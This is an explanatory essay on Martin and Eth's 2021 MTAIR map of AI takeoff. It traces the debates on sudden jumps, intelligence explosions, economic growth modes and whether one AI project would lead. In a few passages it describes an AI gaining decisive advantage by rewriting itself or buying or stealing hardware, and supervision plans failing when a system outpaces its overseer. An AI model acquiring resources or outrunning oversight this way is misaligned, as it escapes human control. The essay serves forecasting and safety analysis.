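# The MTAIR takeoff model: Martin and Eth's 2021 map of sudden, explosive and gradual AI progress

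## Before the model: the dispute over sudden and gradual AI progress, 2008 to 2021

In September 2021 Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth published *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the fourth post in a series on Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project to map the disagreements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The post is about "takeoff", the transition from AI just short of human ability to AI far beyond it. Writers on takeoff had long been divided into those who expected it to be fast and those who expected it to be slow. Martin and Eth split this dispute into four questions: whether AI capability will jump suddenly near the human level, whether AI that improves AI will set off runaway progress, how fast the economy will grow afterwards, and whether many comparable systems will share the new capability or a few will hold it. They mapped how the answers affect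 one another and which questions are cruxes, meaning that a different answer would change someone's conclusion. They did not assign probabilities to the answers.

Martin and Eth's map centers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that, singly or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, or can quickly learn to. They preferred this term to the more common "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because many readers take the more common terms to carry assumptions about the nature of intelligence. They define a discontinuity as a very large and sudden jump in AI capability above the earlier trend, occurring near HLMI and caused by something other than self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is AI speeding up AI progress so much that the rate of progress becomes nearly vertical over a large range. Earlier writers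 had used both terms more loosely and had often conflated them.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, an event nicknamed "foom". Their long series of blog posts is now a book.

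Yudkowsky thought AI progress could be sudden, and he took the human brain as a precedent. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their genetic material and diverged only a few million years ago, yet in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of his posts in the debate, he called their brains "effectively discontinuous". He guessed that the difference came from a cascade, in which each improvement made the next one possible. Hanson also expected a great acceleration, but a gradual one spread over the whole economy.

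The fullest statement of the sudden view came five years later, when Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reduced the dispute to one quantity, the returns on cognitive reinvestment. The question is how much extra thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get better algorithms or more computing power, and whether it can keep going. To show why the size of the return matters, he described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to k further neutrons. At k = 1.0006 the neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch it climb and shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late. Had k reached 1.0006 from the prompt neutrons alone, those released immediately, the level would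 have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the example to show that a small difference in a rate of return can separate a manageable process from an explosive one, and disclaimed any argument by analogy from uranium to minds.

He then sketched what different values of k would mean for AI. If k is below one, self-improvement dies out. Many search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts w units of work into itself might get back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is about 6.908, using natural logarithms. Adding that to the original 1,000 raises the next return to only 6.915, and a further round leaves it at 6.915, so the process stops almost immediately.

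If k is slightly above one, the result is "combustion". No single AI matters much beside an economy of seven billion people, AI takes over cognitive work piece by piece, and growth shifts gradually to a higher rate. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. He also cited Hanson's prediction that growth would become fast enough for world output to double in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's equations describe an economy where computers running emulations of human brains can replace skilled workers, but leave out any agent smarter than a human, and therefore the possibility that such an agent could design an even smarter one.

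Yudkowsky expected k to be well above one. Humans have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers for millennia, but they could never enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. The first system to get sustained returns might leave everyone else behind. His evidence for high returns was that evolution, judging by the fossil record, did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concedes in a footnote that this is "incredibly oversimplified". He ends the report by posing the shape of the return curve as an open problem, and it was still open when Martin and Eth drew their map.

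### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for gradual progress in his essay "Takeoff speeds". He reasoned that a somewhat worse version of a thing is nearly always easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. He therefore expected weaker AI to make the economy grow by perhaps 50 per cent a year, years before stronger AI could make it grow by 100 per cent. He thought the history of technology supported this view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

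Christiano also gave "slow" a testable definition. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the intervals could overlap, any takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, because the four years around it would also contain a doubling.

Christiano's slow takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. At 3 per cent growth a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, and Christiano expected even faster growth to follow. According to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, he compared the change to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff could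 well be moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano warned that governments would have only a few years to respond while the world changed very quickly.

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts, a group that gathers historical evidence on the future of AI, examined how unusual a fast takeoff, in his sense, would be. It searched estimates of gross world product for any period in which output doubled in n years without having doubled earlier in 4n years or fewer. It found one such period between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years after never having doubled in 4,000 or fewer, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The figures for such remote times are rough, but by this test even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, and a fast one would have no precedent in the last five thousand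 years.

Christiano thought the real disagreement was about what the world would look like before very powerful AI exists. He expected weaker systems to have already transformed it, while his opponents expected it to look much as it did in 2018, except that somebody would be about to get an overwhelming advantage. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the dispute, someone who expects a slow takeoff has reason to spend less effort on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on building the capacity to steer governments and companies as the technology arrives. The same essay puts Christiano's own probability of a fast takeoff at roughly one third.

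### What the history of technology shows

Both camps agreed that most technologies improve gradually, but disagreed about whether AI would too. AI Impacts' 2018 review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, examines eleven arguments that AI is an exception. AI Impacts concluded that none of them gave good reason to think a large discontinuity was more likely than the "extremely low base rate" for technology in general would suggest, but it considered the question open and said what evidence would change its mind.

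One argument for sudden AI progress is that humans are vastly more successful than other apes in certain ways despite the short evolutionary distance between them, so ability may leap somewhere near the human level. AI Impacts replied that evolution selected for getting by physically and socially in the short term, rather than for the things humans now excel at, and that by this measure the lead of humans over earlier hominids is much less obvious. If evolution had selected for human-like achievement, it might well have produced chimp-sized brains along the way that were human-like but a little worse. AI Impacts added that human success may owe more to language and shared innovation than to superior individual minds.

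AI Impacts was not persuaded that self-improvement would cause a jump in progress. It argued that positive feedback loops are common but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate anything, so someone who expects this one to do so needs a further reason. It also did not accept that cheap copying would create a jump. A developer with one advanced system can make thousands more at little cost, but the same is true of any software, and each copy normally replaces something only slightly worse. AI Impacts thought copying could enlarge an existing discontinuity but could not see how it would start one.

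Yudkowsky was unpersuaded. Rob Bensinger posted Yudkowsky's first reactions, with some from Nate Soares, on 1 March 2018 as *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. Yudkowsky did not find it obvious why "evolution wasn't trying" should answer the observation that hominids got better at science and engineering so quickly. His objection was reasonable, because if a process makes a large gain in an ability it is not seeking, the gain may be easy to find. The reply from AI Impacts removes evolution as proof of a jump but does not show that the path to general intelligence is smooth. Soares thought the framing missed his view. He expected someone to build a new system with a much steeper learning curve, more than he expected one system to leap as it learned. The new system could pass all of human knowledge in an afternoon soon after it came online. Katja Grace of AI Impacts answered that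 this was what she had meant by a discontinuity all along, one system doing much better than the system before it.

The review's "base rate" came from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases last expanded in April 2020. The researchers picked a measure, such as the speed of a message across the Atlantic, estimated its past rate of progress, and calculated how many years of progress at that rate each new record added at once. In their example, a quantity is at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new device takes it to 800. The increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so arriving in five years makes it a discontinuity of 95 years. They called discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those above 100 large, then judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the discontinuity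 "robust".

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends (38 according to its summary and the project's main page). Ten events clearly broke the trend, each bringing more than a century of progress at once. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and the intercontinental missile. Another five events brought clear jumps of 10 to 100 years, and 48 more departed from trends that were too irregular to establish a clear break.

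Nuclear weapons show how the measurement works and how much it depends on judgement. The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of its own weight. Over about a thousand years it rose from around 0.5 to around 2, and in 1945 it jumped to about 4,500. If the old trend was a straight line, rising by 0.0015 a year, the bomb came some three million years ahead of it. If the trend was exponential, doubling every 500 years, the step from 2 to 4,500 is about eleven doublings, or roughly 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts gives about 7,000 years from its fuller data. The jump is enormous either way, but its size depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. It also depends on the measure, since AI Impacts found no clear jump in the explosive force that a given sum of money could buy.

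The same difficulty is greater with ship size. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But ship sizes had been growing more nearly hyperbolically, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend. Anyone who thinks that AI or the economy is already growing hyperbolically will therefore regard some advances as continuous that others consider sudden.

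Twelve of the 38 trends, 32 per cent, contained at least one large and robust discontinuity, but that share is not the odds of a jump in AI. AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain discontinuities, partly by asking the public for suggestions, so the share is at best a loose upper bound for technology at large. The two trends from AI itself, chess ratings and the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012, showed no jump of even ten years' progress. Still, Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, which somewhat weakens the 2018 verdict. She also noticed that 15 of the trends had at some point changed speed sharply, and that in 14 of those a change of speed coincided with a discontinuity, so a jump may be the start of faster progress.

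### Pulling the questions apart

In 2020, people were still conflating the claim that AI progress will be very fast with the claim that it will break from earlier progress. In February of that year, Martin published a post arguing that the classic case for an intelligence explosion supports only the first claim. If an AI above the human level in every relevant respect could improve itself rapidly, progress would be very fast once such an AI existed. But progress could reach that speed either gradually or suddenly from the present, when AI speeds up research only slightly.

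Martin expected AI's ability to help with AI research to develop gradually, as most abilities do. AI that speeds up research a little would come first, then AI that speeds it up a good deal, and only later AI that speeds it up enormously. Progress would therefore accelerate all the way up to the human level, and HLMI would arrive sooner than it would without the earlier help. Self-improvement would produce a discontinuity only if there were also a threshold, like the critical mass of a bomb, below which systems make a few improvements and then stall, and above which each improvement makes the next possible. He thought that whether intelligence has such a threshold depends on how AGI will work, and that this is very hard to settle before anyone has built it.

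He thought the answer mattered for safety research. If capability rises steadily, however fast, people might use each generation of AI to help supervise the next. That plan probably fails if a new system is too far ahead of the one supervising it.

Martin's definition of a discontinuity in this 2020 post was broader than the one he later adopted with Eth. It included sudden jumps in either capability or its rate of change, so self-improvement that began abruptly at some threshold counted as a discontinuity. The 2021 model treats self-improvement separately and uses "discontinuity" only for jumps from other causes. With this narrower definition, the model can show that Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky expects a jump before it.

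The map grew out of an informal diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019, showing the main hypotheses about AI risk and the links between them. The MTAIR project, which Eth led with David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, set out to extend that diagram and eventually turn it into a quantitative model that would use simulations to calculate the probabilities of outcomes from experts' estimates. The 2021 posts belong to the earlier, qualitative stage.

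The team built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing decision models on screen. Each node is one question or quantity, such as whether there will be an intelligence explosion. A module is a group of nodes that together yield one or more answers, which other modules can use. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should change one's estimate of the second. The first is often a cause of the second, but not always. For example, an arrow runs from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs that researchers still have to make, because if HLMI is coming soon, there are probably few left. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about a loop in which better AI does better AI research. Because the arrows never form a circle, Martin and Eth could not draw this as a loop and had to represent it as a yes-or-no question, with the conditions for "yes" leading into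 it.

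## September 2021: how the model treats a sudden jump and an intelligence explosion

In 2021 nobody had built HLMI, so the MTAIR team looked at similar things for clues about how hard HLMI would be to improve. They collected these clues in a module called Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence, which Martin and Eth use for their questions about both a sudden jump and an intelligence explosion.

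### Evidence from analogies

The module covers five areas: human evolution, machine learning, human culture, the history of AI and the human brain. Each contains claims that would make further improvements in intelligence look easier or harder. If human ancestors' intelligence rose quickly without stronger natural selection for it, evolution was probably not solving ever harder problems. In machine learning, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write a working app from a short prompt, although nobody had designed it to do that. Hanson proposed a test that might point the other way. If the field advanced in leaps, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations.

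Human culture is harder to interpret. The scientific method gave people far more control over nature without changing their brains, so an AI might also gain a lot from a better way of organizing its work. But AI never had to rely on slow human speech, and it may have made most of these gains before it reaches the human level. The main claim from the history of AI is the "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. People with much the same brain design differ widely in scientific ability, which suggests that small changes to a design can matter a lot.

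The module has four outputs: how hard the next small improvement is at HLMI, whether improvements beyond HLMI become harder at an exponential rate or faster, whether intelligence has an upper limit not far above the human level, and whether "previous intelligence is a bottleneck". Despite its name, this kind of bottleneck favours an explosion, because it means that progress is limited mainly by how intelligent the researchers are. If progress is limited by experiments or factories instead, smarter researchers help much less.

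For the two outputs about difficulty, the team used a naive Bayes classifier, a standard way of combining pieces of evidence. It starts with the odds that improvements are easy rather than hard, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each claim:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for claim 1 × ratio for claim 2 × …

The ratio is the probability that the claim would be true if improvements were easy, divided by the probability that it would be true if they were hard. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the odds that improvements are easy start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that the human neocortex, the brain's outer layer, would have a uniform structure with probability 60 per cent if improvements are easy and 30 per cent if they are hard. The ratio is 2, so learning that the neocortex is uniform moves the odds to 2 to 1. If the probability of a rapid acceleration in our ancestors'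 intelligence is 60 per cent in the easy case and 40 per cent in the hard case, that ratio is 1.5. Learning that the acceleration happened then moves the odds to 3 to 1, a 75 per cent probability that improvements are easy.

The method separates doubt about whether a claim is true from doubt about how much it matters. Anatomists might be 70 per cent sure that the neocortex is uniform. Based on that claim alone, the probability of easy improvements is 67 per cent if the claim is true and 36 per cent if it is false, which gives a weighted average of 58 per cent.

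The classifier is "naive" because it assumes that the claims are independent once we know whether improvements are easy or hard. If we add a third claim with a ratio of 2, that the human genome is so small that the brain's design must be simple, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. But a uniform neocortex and a small genome may both be signs of one simple design. If each always came with the other, the genome would add nothing, and the probability should have stayed at 75 per cent. The five areas overlap in the same way. Much of GPT-3's ability came from large-scale computing, so it is also an example of the bitter lesson, and counting both in full would exaggerate the case for easy improvements.

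### A jump to HLMI or beyond it

In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth consider whether AI could jump from something much weaker to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or from HLMI to something much stronger. The chance of a jump to HLMI depends on whether hardware or software is the last obstacle.

If researchers have the right software and are waiting for enough computing power, the chance of a jump depends on how much weaker a system is with slightly less of it. If ability rises steadily with computing power, the final increase makes little difference, so a jump requires ability to depart from its earlier trend just before HLMI. Martin and Eth suspected that the relationship between computing power and ability varies with the type of HLMI, but they gave each type one fixed answer. In comments beneath the post, they admitted that this node probably needs much more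 detail.

A change of method can also break a trend. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says a new training technique will probably follow its own scaling law, the curve that relates performance to computing power, and could be a sudden improvement on existing methods. It still describes large jumps as rare in fields that attract as much effort as AI does, because so many researchers work on separate parts of the problem.

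If software is the last obstacle, Martin and Eth first ask whether the system has missing gears, meaning that it does little until the final part is in place. Their example is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain. An emulation that is 99 per cent finished presumably has far less than 99 per cent of the abilities of a finished one.

In *Missing gear for intelligence*, Issa Rice, who edited the post, distinguishes this idea from a "secret sauce", a great insight into how intelligence works. A missing gear can be a minor design change. Rice lists the gap between chimpanzees and humans as possible evidence for one, but also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that evolution cannot literally have been missing a gear. Every ancestor of humans had to be a working animal, whereas engineers can build a machine before they have all its parts. Rice also cites an argument from Wei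 Dai, a writer on AI risk, that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same architecture as a typical professor's, so a few tweaks might bring a similar gain in AI. This is a reason to think small changes can matter, but it does not show that a nearly complete AI would be almost useless, because the professor's brain already works well.

If there are no missing gears, the chance of a jump depends on how many breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth counted three major paradigms in AI's history (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Using this history as a rough guide, they estimated that an "intermediate" number of breakthroughs remain, and they assumed that these are all about the same size. The last column follows from that assumption.

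| Band | New paradigms | Breakthroughs | Share of the remaining distance covered by each breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0 to 2 | 0 to 9 | A ninth or more |
| Intermediate | 3 to 9 | 10 to 100 | A tenth to a hundredth |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 | Less than a hundredth |

With 5 breakthroughs left, the last one covers a fifth of the remaining distance to HLMI. With 50 left, it covers a fiftieth, and the AI just before it is already almost as useful as HLMI, so only the "few" band suggests a jump. More breakthroughs are probably needed if improvements are hard at HLMI, or if the "hard paths hypothesis" is true, which claims that environments rarely select for general intelligence in any straightforward way. The number also depends on the type of HLMI, since current deep learning probably needs fewer breakthroughs than brain emulation.

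The count of remaining breakthroughs is the weakest part of this module. Martin and Eth had not settled on a definition of a fundamental breakthrough, and the answer can depend on the definition. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four breakthroughs still to come, including cumulative learning and the ability to manage one's own thinking. Four would count as "few". But they thought each of Russell's might stand for a series of breakthroughs as they define them, and if each stands for ten, the total is 40 and the model no longer predicts a jump. The equal-size assumption is also doubtful, since by their own account a paradigm is bigger than a breakthrough. "Few" also includes zero, which means that current methods need only minor refinements and somewhat more computing power. In that case there is no last breakthrough to cause a jump, and the answer should depend on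 the hardware question.

There also isn't always a single list to count. Researchers can often substitute computing power for an insight, or the reverse, and Martin and Eth acknowledged that many paths may lead to the same type of HLMI. The order of discovery matters too. According to *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a companion to Rice's page on missing gears, progress could be gradual even if intelligence has a secret, because researchers might learn it long before they can afford the computers to exploit it.

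A jump from HLMI to something much stronger could happen if the first HLMI overshoots the human level, or if there is a hardware overhang, meaning far more computing power than the first HLMI needs to run. With an overhang, the HLMI's owners could copy it thousands of times or run it much faster. Martin and Eth said in their comments that an overhang only enlarges a jump that something else has caused, though the post can give the impression that an overhang is enough by itself. If AI approaches HLMI gradually, each generation will use more of the spare computing power and so shrink the overhang.

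If there are enough computers to run 10,000 copies of the first HLMI, the effect of copying it depends on what those computers were running before. The gain is small if the copies replace 10,000 slightly weaker systems, but if the previous systems were nearly useless, 10,000 capable systems appear at once. AI Impacts had reached the same conclusion about copying. An earlier map of AI risk, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), lists abundant hardware, faster hardware and smarter software as three separate routes to a rapid takeoff. Martin and Eth's treatment is more convincing, because spare computers do nothing until software can make good use of them.

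### How an intelligence explosion could start

The second module is about whether an intelligence explosion will eventually happen, even if it doesn't happen as soon as HLMI arrives. So Martin and Eth did not make the answer depend directly on which type of HLMI comes first. They assumed that if one type cannot set off an explosion but another can, somebody will eventually build the one that can.

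Martin and Eth expect an explosion through software if HLMI exists and three conditions hold. Improvements must not become exponentially harder, there must be no ceiling just above the human level, and progress must depend more on intelligence than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. Their basic argument is Yudkowsky's, that AI could get sustained returns from using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. In their comments they added a simpler argument. HLMI can by definition do almost all economically useful mental work, including AI research. It should therefore speed up AI research as it speeds up everything else, unless AI research is a special case, which it would be if any of the three conditions failed.

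A simple equation, which is not in the post, shows what is at stake. Let A be AI capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = cA^(1+g)

where c and g are constants and c is positive. If g is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If g is above zero, growth is hyperbolic and each doubling is shorter than the last. If g is below zero, growth is slower than exponential. With g = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next doublings take 6 and 3 months, and the whole endless series fits within 24 months. With g = 0.1 the series also ends, but only after about 15 years.

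Under the equation, the condition about difficulty seems too weak. Suppose AI's research capacity is proportional to A, while the effort needed for each further unit of A is proportional to the square root of A. Difficulty is not growing exponentially, so all three conditions can hold. But A then grows at a rate proportional to its square root, so g is −0.5 and there is no explosion. If research capacity were proportional to the square of A instead, g would be +0.5 and there would be an explosion. An explosion requires research capacity divided by difficulty to grow faster than A, but the model has a node only for difficulty.

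No real process could follow the equation until A becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improving AI, emphasizes that each new generation takes time to build. A curve can become vertical only if that time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which is highly unlikely, according to the study. Suppose that each doubling in the 12, 6, 3 series takes one generation, and that no generation can take less than a month. After the first four doublings, which would take 22.5 months, capability would double every month. The curve would never become vertical, but capability would grow about 4,000-fold in the following year. Martin and Eth require progress only to approach the vertical over a large range, so a minimum generation time does not rule out an explosion in their sense.

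They also describe a path through hardware. HLMI designs better hardware, which runs more copies of HLMI, and the copies design better hardware still. No single AI has to become more intelligent for a given amount of hardware. This path requires that hardware progress speeds up as the number of researchers grows, that improvements don't become much harder, and that hardware can still improve a great deal. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ray Solomonoff sketched a similar process in 1985. If computing speed doubles in two years and AI researchers run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so the series ends within four years. The study objects that faster chips have required ever more labour and capital.

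Yudkowsky had his own doubts about the hardware path. He observed that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, presumably because many discoveries can only be made after earlier ones.

Martin and Eth admitted leaving out a path that combines hardware and software. Better software and better hardware might each speed up progress in the other, and together produce an explosion that neither could sustain alone. Yudkowsky's k is the return on each round of improvement. Suppose k is 0.6 for software alone and 0.6 for hardware alone. Each process dies out by itself, but if the returns simply add up, the total is 1.2 and growth continues. The model can therefore output "no" on both of its paths in a world where an explosion would occur.

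The model also doesn't include an explosion that begins before HLMI. Yudkowsky thought this was possible, because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. An AI might be a worse designer than a human computer scientist but try far more designs, and it could use each improvement immediately in the search for the next. He also considered the possibility that such an AI would be as hopeless at improving AI as mice would be at improving mice. In that case, people would have to do most of the work until AI could do computer science as well as they can. He guessed that the ability needed to start an explosion was in between, well above that of existing programs for automatic design but well below that of a fast, highly parallel von Neumann.

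### Four combinations

The two modules have separate outputs, so there are four possible combinations, and Martin and Eth drew a graph of AI capability for each. With neither a jump nor an explosion, capability rises past HLMI without a sharp break. They place Hanson here, along with people who are sceptical of any dramatic takeoff. With a jump alone, capability leaps near HLMI and then returns to steadier growth. None of the positions they summarize fits this combination, but someone could coherently hold it if they expected the last breakthrough to be large and every later improvement to be exponentially harder.

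If there is an intelligence explosion but no sudden jump, progress accelerates continuously until it is almost vertical, which is how Martin and Eth understand Christiano's view. If there are both, progress jumps near high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before the almost vertical rise, which is Yudkowsky's view. The jump and the explosion are separate questions in the model, but their answers are related, because evidence from the analogies module that improvements are easy at HLMI often also suggests that they stay easy beyond it.

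### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

The software path can be no more likely than the least likely of its three conditions, so the bottleneck node alone can block it. Martin and Eth acknowledged that this node is a significant crux and probably needs more detail, since AI might be unable to speed up many physical processes. When the team introduced the series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, they described the whole model as preliminary and invited critiques.

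One problem is that the node allows only a yes or no answer. If thinking takes up 80 per cent of the time in AI research and waiting for experiments takes up the other 20 per cent, even infinitely fast thinking would make the research only five times faster. If waiting took up 1 per cent, the limit would be 100 times faster. Both are bottlenecks, but they would lead to very different takeoffs.

Sceptics of an explosion think the physical part is large. The AI researcher François Chollet compares improving a mind without changing its surroundings to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. Ben Garfinkel, who has examined the classic arguments about AI risk, notes that making computer hardware involves many different tasks, including building factories.

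Yudkowsky had discussed the same objection. He accepted that faster thinking might do little for particle physics or astronomy, where researchers schedule every minute on the accelerator or telescope. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are limited by the researchers' thinking, not the equipment. If instruments did become the limit, people and AIs would invest more in faster ones. Building instruments takes longer than rewriting algorithms, however, and he conceded that this might slow an intelligence explosion, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. Finally, he argued that a superintelligence could extract far more from existing data, and might need few new experiments before it found a much faster way to act on the world.

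Each side can point to fields of research that support it, and Yudkowsky's examples suggest that the answer varies by field. The model depends on the answer for AI research in particular, but in 2021 it had no nodes for how much of that work is thinking and how much is waiting for computers to finish experiments. The dispute continues in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which lists a "persistent bottleneck" position as a third view of takeoff and reports critics' reply that highly capable systems may find ways around bottlenecks that look fixed today.

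## September 2021: from AI capability to economic growth and concentration of power

A jump and an intelligence explosion are both changes in what AI can do. In the second half of *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth consider how such changes would affect the rest of the world. They ask how fast the economy would grow once HLMI is a mature technology, and whether there would be many comparable HLMI systems or only a few leading ones.

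### How fast the economy would grow

In the Takeoff Speed module, Martin and Eth assume that if there is an intelligence explosion, the economy will grow roughly hyperbolically along with AI capability until it reaches physical limits. They assume that without an explosion, the economy will switch to a new exponential mode, with a constant doubling time much shorter than today's.

Martin and Eth estimate the economy's new doubling time in two steps. They start with an outside view, an estimate based on similar past events. The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions both sped up growth enormously, and another change on that scale would give a doubling time of "perhaps days to weeks". They then adjust this figure for how easy AI is to improve. They expect faster growth if AI is not difficult to improve at HLMI, does not become much harder to improve beyond it and is not near a limit, and slower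 growth if these conditions do not hold.

Martin and Eth planned to express the result as a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the doubling time by the same amount. To use invented numbers, if the middle estimate were two weeks and one standard deviation were a factor of ten, the doubling time would have a 68 per cent probability of lying between 1.4 days and 20 weeks. They wanted a wide spread because their uncertainty about the growth rate covered several orders of magnitude.

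The Takeoff Speed module's listed inputs include rising difficulty and a low ceiling, but not physical delays, which can also block the software path to an explosion. If AI were easy to improve in every other way, and only slow experiments and factory-building prevented an explosion, the adjustment would raise the module's estimate of economic growth above the historical one, although physical delays ought to lower it.

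Hyperbolic growth can also be slower than exponential growth for a time. If its doublings took 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, a hyperbolic economy would need almost two years to get its doubling time below two weeks. Until then, an economy already growing exponentially with a two-week doubling time would be far ahead.

### Hanson's growth modes

The post does not show how it arrived at "days to weeks", but Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had reached much the same figure. He used estimates of world output since two million BC, mostly derived from population, because for most of history extra output fed more people instead of making people richer. He then fitted curves in which the economy passes through a series of growth modes, each with its own doubling time.

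In the version Hanson preferred, which he revised in 2000, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Farming therefore grew about 246 times as fast as hunting (224,000 ÷ 909), and industry about 144 times as fast as farming (909 ÷ 6.3). Output will double every 9 days if the next growth mode is 246 times as fast as industry, or every 16 days if it is 144 times as fast. Hanson calculated that such a mode would multiply output by more than all the growth since two million BC within six years of becoming noticeable.

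Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time, however. World output was doubling about every 15 years, which Hanson's curve treats as a stage in a long transition to faster growth. He also tried a simpler curve that adds the modes together, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but the next doubling time could be from about three weeks to four years, depending on which past speed-up repeats.

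Hanson then checked what each curve would have predicted from data up to 1900. The simpler curve predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century and the preferred curve predicted 22-fold, while output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred curve gave nearly the same industrial doubling time as before, 6.4 years, so Hanson trusted it more for growth rates than for dates. However, the narrow range of 9 to 16 days comes from the preferred curve, which predicted twentieth-century growth less accurately.

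Hanson used rounder numbers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* in 2008, with doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years. He estimated that growth had sped up about 250-fold and then about 60-fold, and concluded that output would soon double every week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. His range better fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years. At the world's actual growth rate, the outside view gives doubling times of weeks to months rather than days to weeks.

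There are also only two transitions between these three modes. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thought Hanson's projection reasonable as a best guess. But he wrote in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

Hanson's 2008 article gives a reason, independent of the pattern, to expect a new mode. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes on wages, so machines that could do most mental work would relieve the economy's main shortage, which is labor. Companies could make these machines much faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows. Hanson stressed that the machines would not have to become any more intelligent. If he is right, growth depends more on how cheaply people can copy HLMI than on how hard the next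 improvement is, and Martin and Eth's second step adjusts for the difficulty of improvement, the less important factor.

### One leader or many

Martin and Eth next consider whether HLMI will be "distributed by default". They leave aside a Manhattan Project-style effort to concentrate most of the world's research, which they cover elsewhere in the model.

Martin and Eth took several of their factors from Yudkowsky, who had asked why the leading country does not keep pulling further ahead if knowledge builds on knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3 per cent, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because the human improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. A leading AI project could pull away in the same way if its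 advances stayed within the project, or its competitors could keep up if those advances spread.

Several of the factors do not depend much on the speed of takeoff. A jump near HLMI strongly favours one leader, at least at first, because one project will presumably reach it before the others. Even without a jump, high fixed costs could keep most competitors out. Hanson guessed that the first emulation of a human brain might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Projects that could not afford the first emulation would be unable to make the cheaper copies.

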